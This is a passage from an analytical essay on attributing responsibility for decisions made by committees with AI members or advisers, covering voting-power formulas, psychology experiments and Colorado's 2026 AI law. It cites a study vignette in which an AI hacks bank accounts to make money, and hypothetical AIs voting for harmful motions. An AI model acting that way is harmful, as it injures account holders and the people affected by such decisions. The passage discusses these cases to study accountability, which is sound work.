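Kingsland may not be typical. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that in most of the ChatGPT records journalists obtained from cities in Washington state, staff were fixing code, formatting spreadsheets and summarising notes. Kingsland also has an unusual amount of its drafting on record, and even there it can be uncertain who chose a rule. Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had set the minimum distance of 152 metres that an ordinance requires between small homes and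 existing single-family developments.

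## Do people assign responsibility the way the formulas do?

Psychologists have described a team's game or a committee's vote to people, asked how responsible one member was for the result, and compared the answers with the Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility. The answers partly match it. People consider how close the member came to changing the result, which the formula measures, but also how much the group depended on that member beforehand and how unexpected the member's action was.

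### Team games

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, review two of their earlier experiments and add a third. In the earliest experiment, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure, and participants rated each member's responsibility for the win or loss. When more members succeeded than the team needed, participants gave a successful member less credit the more teammates' results would have had to change before the win depended on that member. The Chockler-Halpern formula predicts this, and it explained the ratings better than the but-for test did. But participants also blamed members more for larger errors, even when the size of the error didn't affect the result.

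In another game, players had to click on a moving dot, and the team won if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. If all four fail, two other players' results have to change before either A or C becomes critical, so both have a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Participants blamed C more. They may have considered how many ways each player could become critical, which the formula doesn't count. A becomes critical only if C and D succeed, whereas C becomes critical if D succeeds together with either A or B.

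The same game also showed that people do more than divide a fixed amount of blame among those who failed. People blamed A less when the player who succeeded was B, who could have replaced A, than when it was C, whom A could not replace. The number of failures was the same in both cases, so dividing the blame equally would have given A the same share.

In the third experiment, Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people how critical player A was for the team before anyone had played, which amounts to a test of voting power. One model they tried was the probability that A would make the difference if every other player was as likely to succeed as to fail, which is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.62, while that of a simple rule of thumb was 0.97. The rule gives full importance to a player whose success is necessary, and divides the importance equally among players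 when any one of them would be enough.

They also suggest a formula that makes almost the same predictions as the rule of thumb. For a vote, it becomes:

importance beforehand = 1 − P(motion passes if the member votes no) ÷ P(motion passes if the member votes yes)

If the other six members of the seven-seat committee vote by coin toss, the motion passes in 22 of the 64 possible cases when the AI votes no and in 42 when it votes yes. The AI's importance is therefore 1 − 22/42 = 0.476.

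| Rule for seven members | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Importance beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| All seven yes votes needed | 0.016 | 1 |
| Four yes votes needed | 0.313 | 0.476 |
| One yes vote is enough | 0.016 | 0.016 |

A member has the same voting power under the first rule as under the last, because under each rule only one combination of the other votes makes the member critical. But people see a great difference between a member the group cannot do without and one any colleague could replace. Coleman's power to prevent action, which is also 1 under unanimity, is closer to how people see it.

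Participants then saw the results of the games and rated A's responsibility from 0 to 100. Their ratings depended on both how close A was to being critical and how important A was to the team beforehand. Under one fixed rule, A's rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change, 58 when one would, and 82 or 90 when A was critical. But in two situations where A's degree of responsibility was 1/2, participants rated A's responsibility 25 in the first and 66 in the second, where A was more important to the team.

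Importance could outweigh closeness. When all four members of a team failed, participants held member A more responsible if the team had needed all four to succeed than if one success would have been enough. The formula gives A a responsibility of 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Across all the situations, the degree of responsibility alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and combining it with importance raised this to 0.90. Combining importance with the plain but-for test gave 0.89, so the overall fit hardly favours the graded formula over the simpler test. This is partly because the two made nearly the same predictions for most of the situations.

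### Committee votes

Halpern himself helped test the formula on voting. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (2015), Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum showed 208 people votes by political committees with three or five members. The 170 situations differed in the number of yes votes required, each member's party, the party that supported the policy, and how everyone voted. Participants rated the responsibility only of members whose vote agreed with the result.

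The model that fitted best explained 62% of the variation in the average ratings:

responsibility = 63.35 + 15.14 × degree of responsibility + 6.66 × importance beforehand − 3.66 × (1 if the member voted as their party would) − 27.03 × fraction of the committee that voted the same way + 8.93 × (1 if the policy passed)

The number of others who voted the same way had the largest effect. In a committee of five, a lone voter gets about 22 points more responsibility than a member of a unanimous committee, if nothing else differs. A voter whose vote is critical gets only 12 points more than one whose vote is four changes away from being critical.

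For the seven-seat committee, the equation predicts that an AI's rating would be about 23 points lower after a 7–0 vote than after a 4–3 vote. Half of the drop comes from the lower degree of responsibility and half from the larger number of members who agreed. This prediction is an extrapolation, since the model was not fitted on committees this large or on AI members. The responsibility formula itself cuts the AI's responsibility by three quarters between the same two votes, so people seem to reduce responsibility for a unanimous vote less than the formula does.

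In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues explain the effects of a voter's party and of how others voted by how surprising they make the vote. Their opening example is Christopher Suprun, a Republican elector from Texas who refused to vote for Donald Trump in 2016. They argue that if Trump had narrowly lost, Republicans would have blamed Suprun more than a Democratic elector who also voted against Trump, because a surprising vote reveals more about the voter.

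In a later study, 40 people rated how surprising and how important one member's vote was in 27 committee votes. Their answers predicted other people's responsibility ratings well in the 24 situations that could be compared (a correlation of 0.86), with importance counting about three times as much as surprise. The responsibility ratings appear to come from the same 208 people as the 2015 study, so this is a new explanation of old data, not a second confirmation. Across all 170 situations, including surprise raised the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.77, although a stricter statistical comparison also favoured including it.

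The number of people who contributed to a result affects how people judge a vote, separately from whether the vote was critical. A lone yes vote that was enough to pass a policy has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of five yes votes that were all necessary. Participants rated the lone vote 22 points more important.

The formula matches people's judgments especially poorly in one comparison. When a single yes vote was enough to pass a policy and all five members voted no, each vote was critical and had a degree of 1. When all five voted yes under the same rule, each vote had a degree of 1/5, a fivefold difference. Yet in Langenhoff and colleagues' ranking of the 24 situations by responsibility, the unanimous yes came 20th and the unanimous no 21st. This may be partly because people generally assign more responsibility for passing a policy than for stopping one.

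### When the decision does harm

Those committees voted on policies that had a number and a sponsoring party but no content. Langenhoff and colleagues' last experiment added content, with 236 people in the final sample. One group read that a committee of five had voted to change the font of government documents to Arial, and another read that it had voted to bring back corporal punishment in schools. Both of these groups rated the responsibility of members who had voted yes. A third group read about corporal punishment and rated how morally wrong each yes vote was.

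| Question | Average rating | Effect of moving from a degree of 0 to 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the new font | 66 | 38 points | 23 to 54 |
| Responsibility for corporal punishment | 78 | 9 points | −6 to 23 |
| Wrongness of voting for corporal punishment | 89 | 0 points | −4 to 4 |

For the font, being critical made a large difference. For corporal punishment, the effect was much smaller and may have been zero, though people still assigned somewhat less responsibility when more members had voted yes. Langenhoff and colleagues suggest that people infer a voter's character from a vote for something harmful, and that character then matters more to them than the voter's causal role. This remains a conjecture because they did not measure what participants inferred about character in this experiment.

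The formula matches people's judgments best when little is at stake, but disputes about responsibility usually concern decisions that hurt someone. This limits the formula's value as a description of public opinion.

### Paying to punish a voter

Ratings cost a participant nothing, so economists instead let people spend money to punish or reward those who decided. In 2015 Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy used this method for votes that members cast one after another. *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the test with more voters, reports that the 2015 study found people punished the pivotal voter most for an unfair outcome.

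Anselm and colleagues put students in Konstanz into groups of five voters and five recipients. The voters voted one after another for a fair or an unfair way of dividing 50 points, for example 5 points for everyone or 9 for each voter and 1 for each recipient. Three votes decided the division. A recipient could then give up a bonus point to punish or reward individual voters. The experiment had three versions, which allowed punishment only, reward only or both. Each version had 30 voters and about 30 recipients.

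In the punishment version, recipients took an average of 1.52 points from the voter who cast the third and deciding vote for the unfair division. They took 1.18 from the first voter to support it and 0.99 from the second. They took less from anyone who supported it after the result was certain. Rewards for fair outcomes followed a similar pattern, but when recipients could both punish and reward, they did not single out the third voter.

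The Chockler-Halpern degree partly matches how recipients punished voters, since late votes have a degree of 0 once the structural model includes the order of voting. But the first three votes for the winning side have equal degrees, and recipients punished the third voter more than the first two. That extra punishment is closer to the thinking behind the Shapley-Shubik index.

The best single predictor of punishment was whether someone had voted for the unfair division, regardless of when they voted or which side won. Even when the fair division won, recipients punished those who had voted against it more than those who had voted for it. The formulas assign no responsibility for the result to voters on the losing side, so recipients were evidently punishing the choice as well as its effect.

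Recipients also disagreed more than the averages show. Half of those in the punishment version hardly punished anyone. Of the rest, some concentrated on the pivotal voter and some on everyone who chose the unfair division, while two focused on the voter who started it. No single formula could describe them all. The voters seemed to expect the pivotal voter to be punished more, because they sometimes left the deciding unfair vote to someone else. A board could likewise leave the deciding vote to an AI by letting it vote last.

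The relevant experiment for an AI that drafts motions is by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson (2015), who studied members voting at the same time. According to Anselm and colleagues, it found that the power to make proposals plays an important role in whom people hold responsible. Anselm and colleagues themselves found no extra punishment for the first voter to support an outcome. The two results are compatible because that voter only chose between two fixed options and had written neither.

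### When one of the agents is an AI

None of the experiments described so far included an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four that did, with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. They did not learn which member was at fault. The first member was always human, either the participant or an employee, and the second was an AI or another human. Participants divided responsibility between the two by moving a slider, where 100 meant that all of it belonged to the first member.

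| Study and number of participants | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Participant's own | 48 | 41 |
| 2 (602), serious harm | An employee's | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3 (296) | Participant's own | 59 | 48 |
| 4 (601) | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | Participant's own | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy, since participants saw the AI as less free to decide than a human colleague. In the second study, the partner's identity changed the responsibility rating by 12 points, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5 of them. However, participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility and may have been justifying their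 answer, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their analysis plans in advance.

The slider divides a fixed total of responsibility between the human and the AI, so it cannot show whether people hold both fully responsible. In the first study, participants with an AI partner still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

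Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants exactly who had done what and let them rate each agent on a separate scale. In their basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

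| What the AI did | User as a cause | AI as a cause | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Chose hacking as a way to make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the first of these stories, the losses depended on both the instruction and the hacking, so the user and the AI each have a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants thought the losses about equally unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they blamed the user almost twice as much. Their disagreement with the formula therefore cannot come from a different view of what would have happened without one or the other.

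People also rated humans as more of a cause than AIs for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack bank accounts, the person's causal rating was about 92, compared with 80 for the AI when it had made the same choice. When one agent explicitly told the other to hack, participants considered the human the greater cause, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out.

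People's judgments also depended on how the AI was described. In another study, Carro and Lagnado presented the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Mentioning the company that developed the AI also lowered the user's rating, but had little effect on the AI's.

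Both sets of results are consistent with people assigning responsibility to whoever they think was free to decide, even though people assigned more to the human in one and often more to the AI in the other. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner and left the cause of the mistake open. Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with the human who used it, and people assigned more responsibility to the AI only when it was described as having chosen the harmful act.

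Other research is also divided. Carro and Lagnado cite work on self-driving vehicles by Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), in which people blamed the system more than the human. Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that people judged the two similarly in healthcare, whereas Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision about farming. The setting matters, and none of these experiments involved an AI with a seat on a board.

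If autonomy is what counts, people would treat an AI director differently depending on how they think it votes. A director that weighs each motion for itself resembles the AI that chose to hack, while one that votes as management configured it resembles the AI that followed an instruction. In the second case, people would probably hold management responsible. The minutes and the degree of responsibility of the AI's vote would be the same in both cases.

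### How much should intuition count?

Matching all these judgments would not make a measure correct. The measure would have to halve a user's causal role when someone describes the AI as two components, and rate a vote as more responsible because the voter's party opposed the policy. These rules may describe people's reactions well, but they are poor rules for an auditor, especially since a company can choose how to describe its AI.

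Some of the mismatch also comes from the word "responsible", which people can take to mean causation, character or wrongdoing. They can separate these when asked. In Langenhoff and colleagues' experiments, ratings of how wrong a vote was did not change with the other votes. Ratings of how important a vote was for the result correlated at 0.92 with a model built from the Chockler-Halpern degree and the number of contributors. The formula is therefore better suited to answering a narrow question about causes than to deciding who is to blame.

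Popular judgment still matters when a measure is meant to settle a dispute. Suppose an AI and three human directors approve a harmful investment by 4–3. The formula gives all four a degree of 1, but shareholders who think the AI had no real choice are unlikely to accept that it was as responsible as the directors. After a 7–0 vote, each director could cite a degree of 1/4, but the corporal punishment experiment suggests that this would persuade few of the people harmed by the decision.

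## Which measure suits accountability for an AI's influence?

Accountability involves two tasks. Before an AI joins a committee, its owners have to decide how much influence it may have, and they know little beyond the voting rule. After a decision has harmed someone, a court, regulator or shareholder has to decide who answers for it, and by then the votes are on record.

### Setting a limit beforehand

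The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the strongest candidate for setting a limit. It needs no voting record, and replacing the AI with a newer model doesn't change it. Before granting the AI a veto, a board can use the measure to see that the veto would more than double the AI's voting power. If the board wants the AI to be able to stop motions but not push them through, Coleman's measures show how far each voting rule achieves that. The Shapley-Shubik index is an alternative for a board that expects nearly everyone to support some motions and almost no one to support others, or that wants to state the limit as a percentage of all voting power.

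A limit on voting power doesn't restrict influence through advice, so a board with an AI adviser should limit the effect of the advice. That effect depends on how members respond, so the board can measure it only once the AI is in use, for example by sealing half of its recommendations until after the vote and comparing how often decisions match the sealed and unsealed ones. The board could decide that advice should have no more effect than one ordinary vote. In a committee of seven humans who otherwise vote by coin toss, the AI would stay within that limit if one member always followed its advice, but exceed it if two did.

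The degree of responsibility is mainly a measure to apply after a decision, but it can also set a limit in advance. A board could demand that the AI's vote never be critical, and the simplest way to ensure this is to require four human yes votes for every motion. The AI's voting power is then 0, which makes it an adviser whose opinion the secretary records as a vote. A company that promises humans will always decide needs this rule or something like it.

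### A legal test of influence

Legislators have also had to define influence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, covers automated decisions about individuals in jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It could apply to a company's hiring committee with an AI as member or adviser, but not to a board approving an investment. The law applies when an AI's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring people, recommending a decision or otherwise "meaningfully altering" how people make it.

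The law replaced one from 2024 that never took effect. Under the earlier wording, given in Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act*, an output counted if it assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". That test concerns capacity, as voting power does, so any seat with a Penrose-Banzhaf measure above 0 meets it, even one that is critical in 1 case out of 64. Under the new wording, the output must have affected this particular decision, which is closer to the degree of responsibility. The two still differ, because an output that changed how people decided might count even if the result would have been the same without it.

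The state's Department of Law adopted rules under the new law on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a court order bars the state's attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request.

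The drafts of these rules show how hard it is to define influence, though the adopted text may differ in detail. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling or incidental, and not merely because other factors mattered more. The second is more generous to companies and says an AI's output may be de minimis if independent factors played "a significantly larger role".

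The generous definition could give a badly wrong result in a committee. If a seven-seat hiring committee rejects an applicant by four votes to three, with the AI voting against, the AI's share of the responsibility is 1/4, and a lawyer could argue that the three human votes against played a much larger role. But the applicant would have got the job if the AI had voted the other way, so its degree of responsibility is 1. The drafts refer to a single decision-maker, so applying them to a committee is an extrapolation, but anyone who does so should use an absolute measure rather than a share.

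Under both August options, the law presumes influence if the AI produced something like a score or recommendation about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it before deciding, and the decision was consistent with it. This is a test of agreement, like Penrose's success rate before he corrected for chance agreement. If seven members read the AI's recommendation, ignore it and decide by tossing coins, the result still matches the recommendation half the time. The presumption also misses the influence of an AI that the members distrust so much that they always do the opposite of what it recommends.

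These errors matter less than they would in a formula because a company can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the stricter August option, it could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. A committee that did this could also calculate the advice's degree of responsibility. Suppose seven human members vote 4–3 to hire an applicant, read the AI's recommendation to reject, and then vote 2–5. Without the two changed votes, the applicant would have been hired, so the advice has a degree of 1. If the vote had instead gone from 2–5 to 0–7, two members would still have switched, but the applicant would have been rejected anyway, and the degree would be 1/3. Both figures assume that the recommendation, rather than the discussion after it, changed the members' minds.

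At a hearing in October, people disagreed most about cases in which the AI and an independent human reviewer reach the same result. According to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), some wanted the standard to depend on whether the decision-maker relied on the AI, while others supported the presumption. Structural models show why agreement alone can't settle this. Suppose an AI and a manager both recommend rejecting an applicant, and the company rejects them:

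| How the company decides | Degree of responsibility of the AI's output |
|---|---|
| The manager decides and pays no attention to the AI | 0 |
| Either the AI or the manager can reject an applicant | 1/2 |
| The manager does whatever the AI recommends | 1 |

The but-for test would miss the AI's part in the middle case, because the manager would have rejected the applicant anyway. People who want a test of reliance are right to ask, in effect, which of these models is true. Under the presumption, the company has to prove the answer, which is reasonable because an applicant can't see how the manager worked.

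The Department's October draft would make the burden fairly heavy. In one example, reported by National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the draft presumes that a tool that scores candidates for promotion influences the decision, even though the manager also interviews every candidate and reads their files. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists other relevant evidence, such as whether the company tells staff in internal documents to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the AI uses data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that having a human review each output does not exempt a company.

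Neither the law nor the August proposal sets a threshold for an AI's influence, and it is hard to see which threshold would work. A minimum voting power would exempt every AI that only advises, since it has no vote. A minimum effect of advice would require an experiment that few companies have run. A minimum degree of responsibility would let a company fall below the threshold by enlarging the committee.

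The law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, translate or draft information for human review. This exception is sensible for advanced writing aids, but a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could change every vote on the committee, and its degree of responsibility for the rejection would then be 1.

A rejected applicant may also be given the wrong kind of figure. The August proposal, described in National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), includes an example notice stating that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. That describes the rule, which would be the same for every applicant. The applicant cannot tell from it whether they would have been hired without the AI's score.

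### A harmful vote that happened not to count

The strongest argument for using the degree of responsibility after a decision has done harm is that it is based on what the members did. A director's voting power is the same whether they opposed a harmful motion or cast the vote that carried it, and it stays the same when the committee decides nothing, so it cannot show whether anyone caused an outcome.

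But measures based on the result depend partly on luck. Suppose that in the company whose shareholders have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with a quota of 51, the first three approve a plan to dump waste in a river. The third shareholder's vote is not a cause, but it would have been critical if the second and fourth shareholders had each voted the other way, even though the third shareholder's own choice would have been the same. Philosophers call it moral luck when people are judged partly by things they do not control.

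Braham and van Hees hold that this shareholder may still deserve blame, which favours a measure calculated before the vote. If the other four each decide their vote by tossing a coin, the third shareholder's vote is critical in 3 of 16 cases, and that figure doesn't depend on how the others actually vote. But the fourth shareholder also has 15 votes and the same voting power, so measuring blame by voting power would blame the two equally, even though the fourth voted against the plan.

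The degree of blame solves this problem because it depends on the member's own vote and expectations, not on how the others actually voted. It is therefore the better guide to how a member behaved. Compensation for a particular loss also requires a causal link to it, and someone can behave badly without causing the loss. If an assassin's bullet misses because a faster assassin has already killed the victim, the slower assassin did something terrible but did not cause the death.

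Judging an AI's conduct mostly means deciding whether to retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Suppose an AI voted for ten harmful motions and the humans defeated six of them. Its degree of responsibility for harm is 0 in those six cases, but they are as informative about the AI as the other four. A company that reviewed only the decisions that led to harm would ignore more than half of its evidence.

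### Responsibility diluted by design

A member's degree of responsibility falls as the majority grows, so a company can lower it by adding members who will vote yes. The table shows one yes voter's degree of responsibility when committees of different sizes, each using simple majority rule, pass a harmful motion unanimously.

| Members | Degree of responsibility | Voting power | Share | Recursive efficacy score |
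|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.143 | 0.571 |
| 15 | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.067 | 0.533 |
| 31 | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.032 | 0.516 |

In every row, the members' degrees of responsibility add up to between 1.5 and 2, so enlarging the committee mostly spreads responsibility more thinly. Each member's voting power also falls, but more slowly. Abizadeh and Vetta's efficacy score hardly falls, which makes it more useful for accountability than as a measure of power.

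Extra seats dilute a member's degree only if the new members join the majority. In a committee of 15 that passes a motion 8–7, each yes voter still has a degree of 1. Lowering the quota also dilutes responsibility. If one yes vote were enough to pass a motion in the seven-seat committee, each member's degree after a unanimous vote would fall from 1/4 to 1/7, but harmful motions would be much easier to pass.

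Dilution is easier with AI members than with human ones. A company would have to find, pay and insure eight more human directors, but it could add eight AI seats in an afternoon. If all eight run on the same model, a single variable should represent them, as with any bloc, even though the minutes would show eight separate votes.

The NESS test avoids this because it gives a yes-or-no answer. In every committee in the table, each yes vote is a necessary element of some sufficient set, so each is a cause of the harm. A regulator could use the test to establish who contributed, then set each person's penalty based on what they knew and could have done. The degree of responsibility would still be useful evidence of how easily one person could have stopped the decision, but a low degree should not by itself reduce the penalty.

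Colorado's law also lets a person who suffers an adverse decision ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the AI's output. If a committee of 31 unanimously rejects an applicant and the reviewer upholds the rejection, each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/16, but the reviewer has a degree of 1 because the reviewer alone could have reversed it. Adding committee members would not change the reviewer's degree.

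### What the AI knew and could have done

Formulas for voting power and causation leave out most of what people ordinarily consider before holding someone responsible. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a definition that an AI could both satisfy and use in its own decisions. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Control: the agent had control over its action. For current AI systems, Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of the program.
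- Causation: the action caused the outcome.
- Knowledge: the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else.

For causation, Beckers uses a stricter form of the NESS test. The action must belong to a chain of NESS causes leading to the outcome, and there must be an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or part of it. For a simple vote, this test gives the same result as the ordinary NESS test. It differs from Halpern's 2015 definition in some cases with a backup cause.

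One such case is a variant of the prisoner example from Hopkins and Pearl, in which C shoots only if B does not. The same structure arises when a company grants a loan if an AI recommends it and a committee confirms the recommendation, or if the chief executive approves it alone. The chief executive decides only if the committee does not confirm. The AI recommends the loan, the committee refuses to confirm it, and the chief executive approves it without having read the recommendation. Under the 2015 definition, the recommendation and the committee's refusal are jointly a cause of the loan. Beckers's definition excludes the recommendation, because it could have worked only through a confirmation that never came. This makes Beckers's definition better for judging whether the AI contributed to a bad loan.

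The knowledge condition can mean two things. Braham and van Hees ask whether the agent failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome, whereas a definition based on work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner asks whether it failed to minimise the probability of the outcome itself. Beckers shows that each has a weakness:

- Someone can choose an action that guarantees an explosion but makes it less likely that the action will count as the cause. Braham and van Hees's condition would excuse them.
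- Members of a firing squad can each be certain that the others will shoot. None of them raises the probability of death, so the other condition would excuse them all.

He therefore combines the two. An agent must first make the harm as unlikely as possible, and if several actions do this equally well, choose the one least likely to be a cause of it. On a board where the other six members always vote yes, an AI cannot prevent a harmful motion, but it can avoid causing the harm by voting no, and it is responsible if it foresees the harm and votes yes.

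Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, different from Chockler and Halpern's. It is a weighted sum of two increases: how much the action raised the probability of the outcome, and how much it raised the probability that the agent would be a cause of it. Both use the agent's own beliefs. For an AI that votes yes in the seven-seat committee, with the passing of the motion as the outcome, they are:

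| What the AI expects of the six humans | Increase in the chance that the motion passes | Increase in the chance of being a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 0.313 | 0.656 |
| Each votes yes 90% of the time | 0.015 | 0.999 |
| All always vote yes | 0 | 1 |

When members vote by coin toss, the middle column is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, so voting power is one part of moral responsibility. On a board that approves almost everything, the two increases differ by almost the maximum possible amount, so the AI's degree of responsibility could be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on the weights given to each. Beckers treats the probability of the outcome as more important when the two conflict, but that does not determine the weights.

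If responsibility depends on the agent's beliefs, a company could also reduce its AI's responsibility by giving it less information. An AI that saw no chance of an investment failing could not have believed that a no vote would avoid the loss, so it would have no responsibility under this measure. Chockler and Halpern's option of using the beliefs an agent should have had prevents this, but an AI does not decide what it is trained on or which documents it receives, so the people who do decide should answer for what it fails to foresee.

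Beckers's control condition also makes people, rather than the AI, responsible in some cases. If a software fault turns a no into a yes, the program did not operate correctly, so the AI is not responsible for the vote even though the vote helped pass the motion. His definition concerns responsibility for consequences, which he regards as weaker than blame. He sets aside responsibility that comes from a role, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on a ship.

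### When nobody is responsible

A committee can produce a result for which none of its members is responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void. They hold a person responsible only if the person has minimal autonomy, which usually includes being able to tell right from wrong; made a causal contribution by the NESS test; and could have acted in a way that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

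In their simplest example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or at Café Central. Each picks one at random, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because going to the other place was no more likely to succeed.

Some apparent responsibility voids disappear when examined. The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses committees that vote on several questions separately and combine the answers. Suppose a three-member panel will approve a contract if the supplier is reliable, the price is fair and the contract is legal. Each member thinks that exactly one condition fails, a different one in each case. Every condition then gets two votes out of three, and the panel approves a contract that all three members think it should reject. Pettit holds that no individual is responsible. But each member cast two yes votes, both critical,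 and could have voted no. By Braham and van Hees's conditions, all three are responsible if we assume, as their article does, that every available alternative was reasonable. That assumption favors the theory, because the alternative here was to vote against one's honest opinion.

If an AI lacks the autonomy Braham and van Hees require, it can create real responsibility voids. One AI seat in the seven-seat committee is not enough under majority rule, because the winning side needs at least four votes and at least three of them are human. Four AI seats could pass a motion against all three humans. With a veto, a single AI can stop a motion that all six humans support, and no human member contributes to the failure. A board can check a proposed rule by asking whether the AI seats alone could pass or block a motion. If they could, someone outside the vote has to be answerable for the AI.

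A void can also arise when humans cast the deciding votes. Suppose a hospital committee must choose between two treatments, either of which could harm patients. An AI recommends one on the basis of data that no member can check, and the members have no better information. If they follow the recommendation and the treatment harms patients, they can say the other option looked no safer. The October draft's question about data that decision-makers can't review would help identify such cases, though it concerns whether the AI influenced the decision, not whether the members are to blame.

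Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of decision procedures, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to be fragmented, so that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, an economics department must choose among Ben and Alice, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied three ways until the chairman picks Ben. Only the chairman is responsible both for hiring a man and for hiring a social choice theorist. Someone who voted for Charlie is responsible only for the first, and someone who voted for Alice only for the second.

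AI drafting splits responsibility in much the same way. When Kingsland's council adopted its backflow ordinance, the humans were responsible for having an ordinance, but the annual charge in it came from ChatGPT's text. If ChatGPT is not a moral agent, nobody may be responsible for the charge unless someone had a duty to read it. Giving one official the duty to read each clause would be more useful than calculating the AI's share of the whole ordinance.

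### Who answers for the AI's vote?

The body that gives the AI a seat should answer to outsiders for the vote, because it chose the system, the voting rule and the papers the AI receives, and it can switch the AI off. It remains answerable even in a void, where no member is responsible, as a captain answers for a ship. The October draft similarly leaves the legal duties of a deployer with the employer that makes the hiring decision, even if a staffing company runs the AI on the employer's behalf. The employer can pay the staffing company to help with those duties.

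Developers have a narrower responsibility. Under Colorado's law, they must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, and how to monitor it. To estimate how much a defect mattered, one can consider how a version of the AI that works as described would have voted. For example, a committee might approve a harmful loan 4–3 with the AI in the majority. If the working version would have voted against the loan, the defect has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it would also have voted for the loan, the defect made no difference. If the developer had warned against using the system for loans, the stronger complaint is against whoever ignored the warning.

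How courts will divide fault is a separate question. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) reports that the law sets out how to allocate fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's own transparency and record-keeping duties, so people cannot sue over breaches of them.

The other members are accountable for their own votes even if they followed the AI's advice, though what they knew may excuse them. A director who asked how the AI reached its forecast and received a convincing but false answer has a better excuse than one who never asked. A director who voted no could still be accountable for supporting the AI's appointment.

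### Records

Each measure requires different records, and many of them cannot be reconstructed later.

| Measure | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Voting power | The voting rule, weights, vetoes and casting votes, with the dates of any changes |
| Degree of responsibility of a vote | How each member voted, plus the order if the chair could announce a result early |
| Degree of responsibility of advice | The advice, when each member read it, and how each member meant to vote beforehand |
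| Effect of advice | Recommendations that were sealed at random, with the votes on those motions |
| Responsibility for a draft | Prompts, every version of the text, and who changed what |
| Degree of blame and Beckers's degree | What the AI and the members expected before the vote, and what information they had |
| Comparison with another system | The exact model version, its settings and the papers it received |

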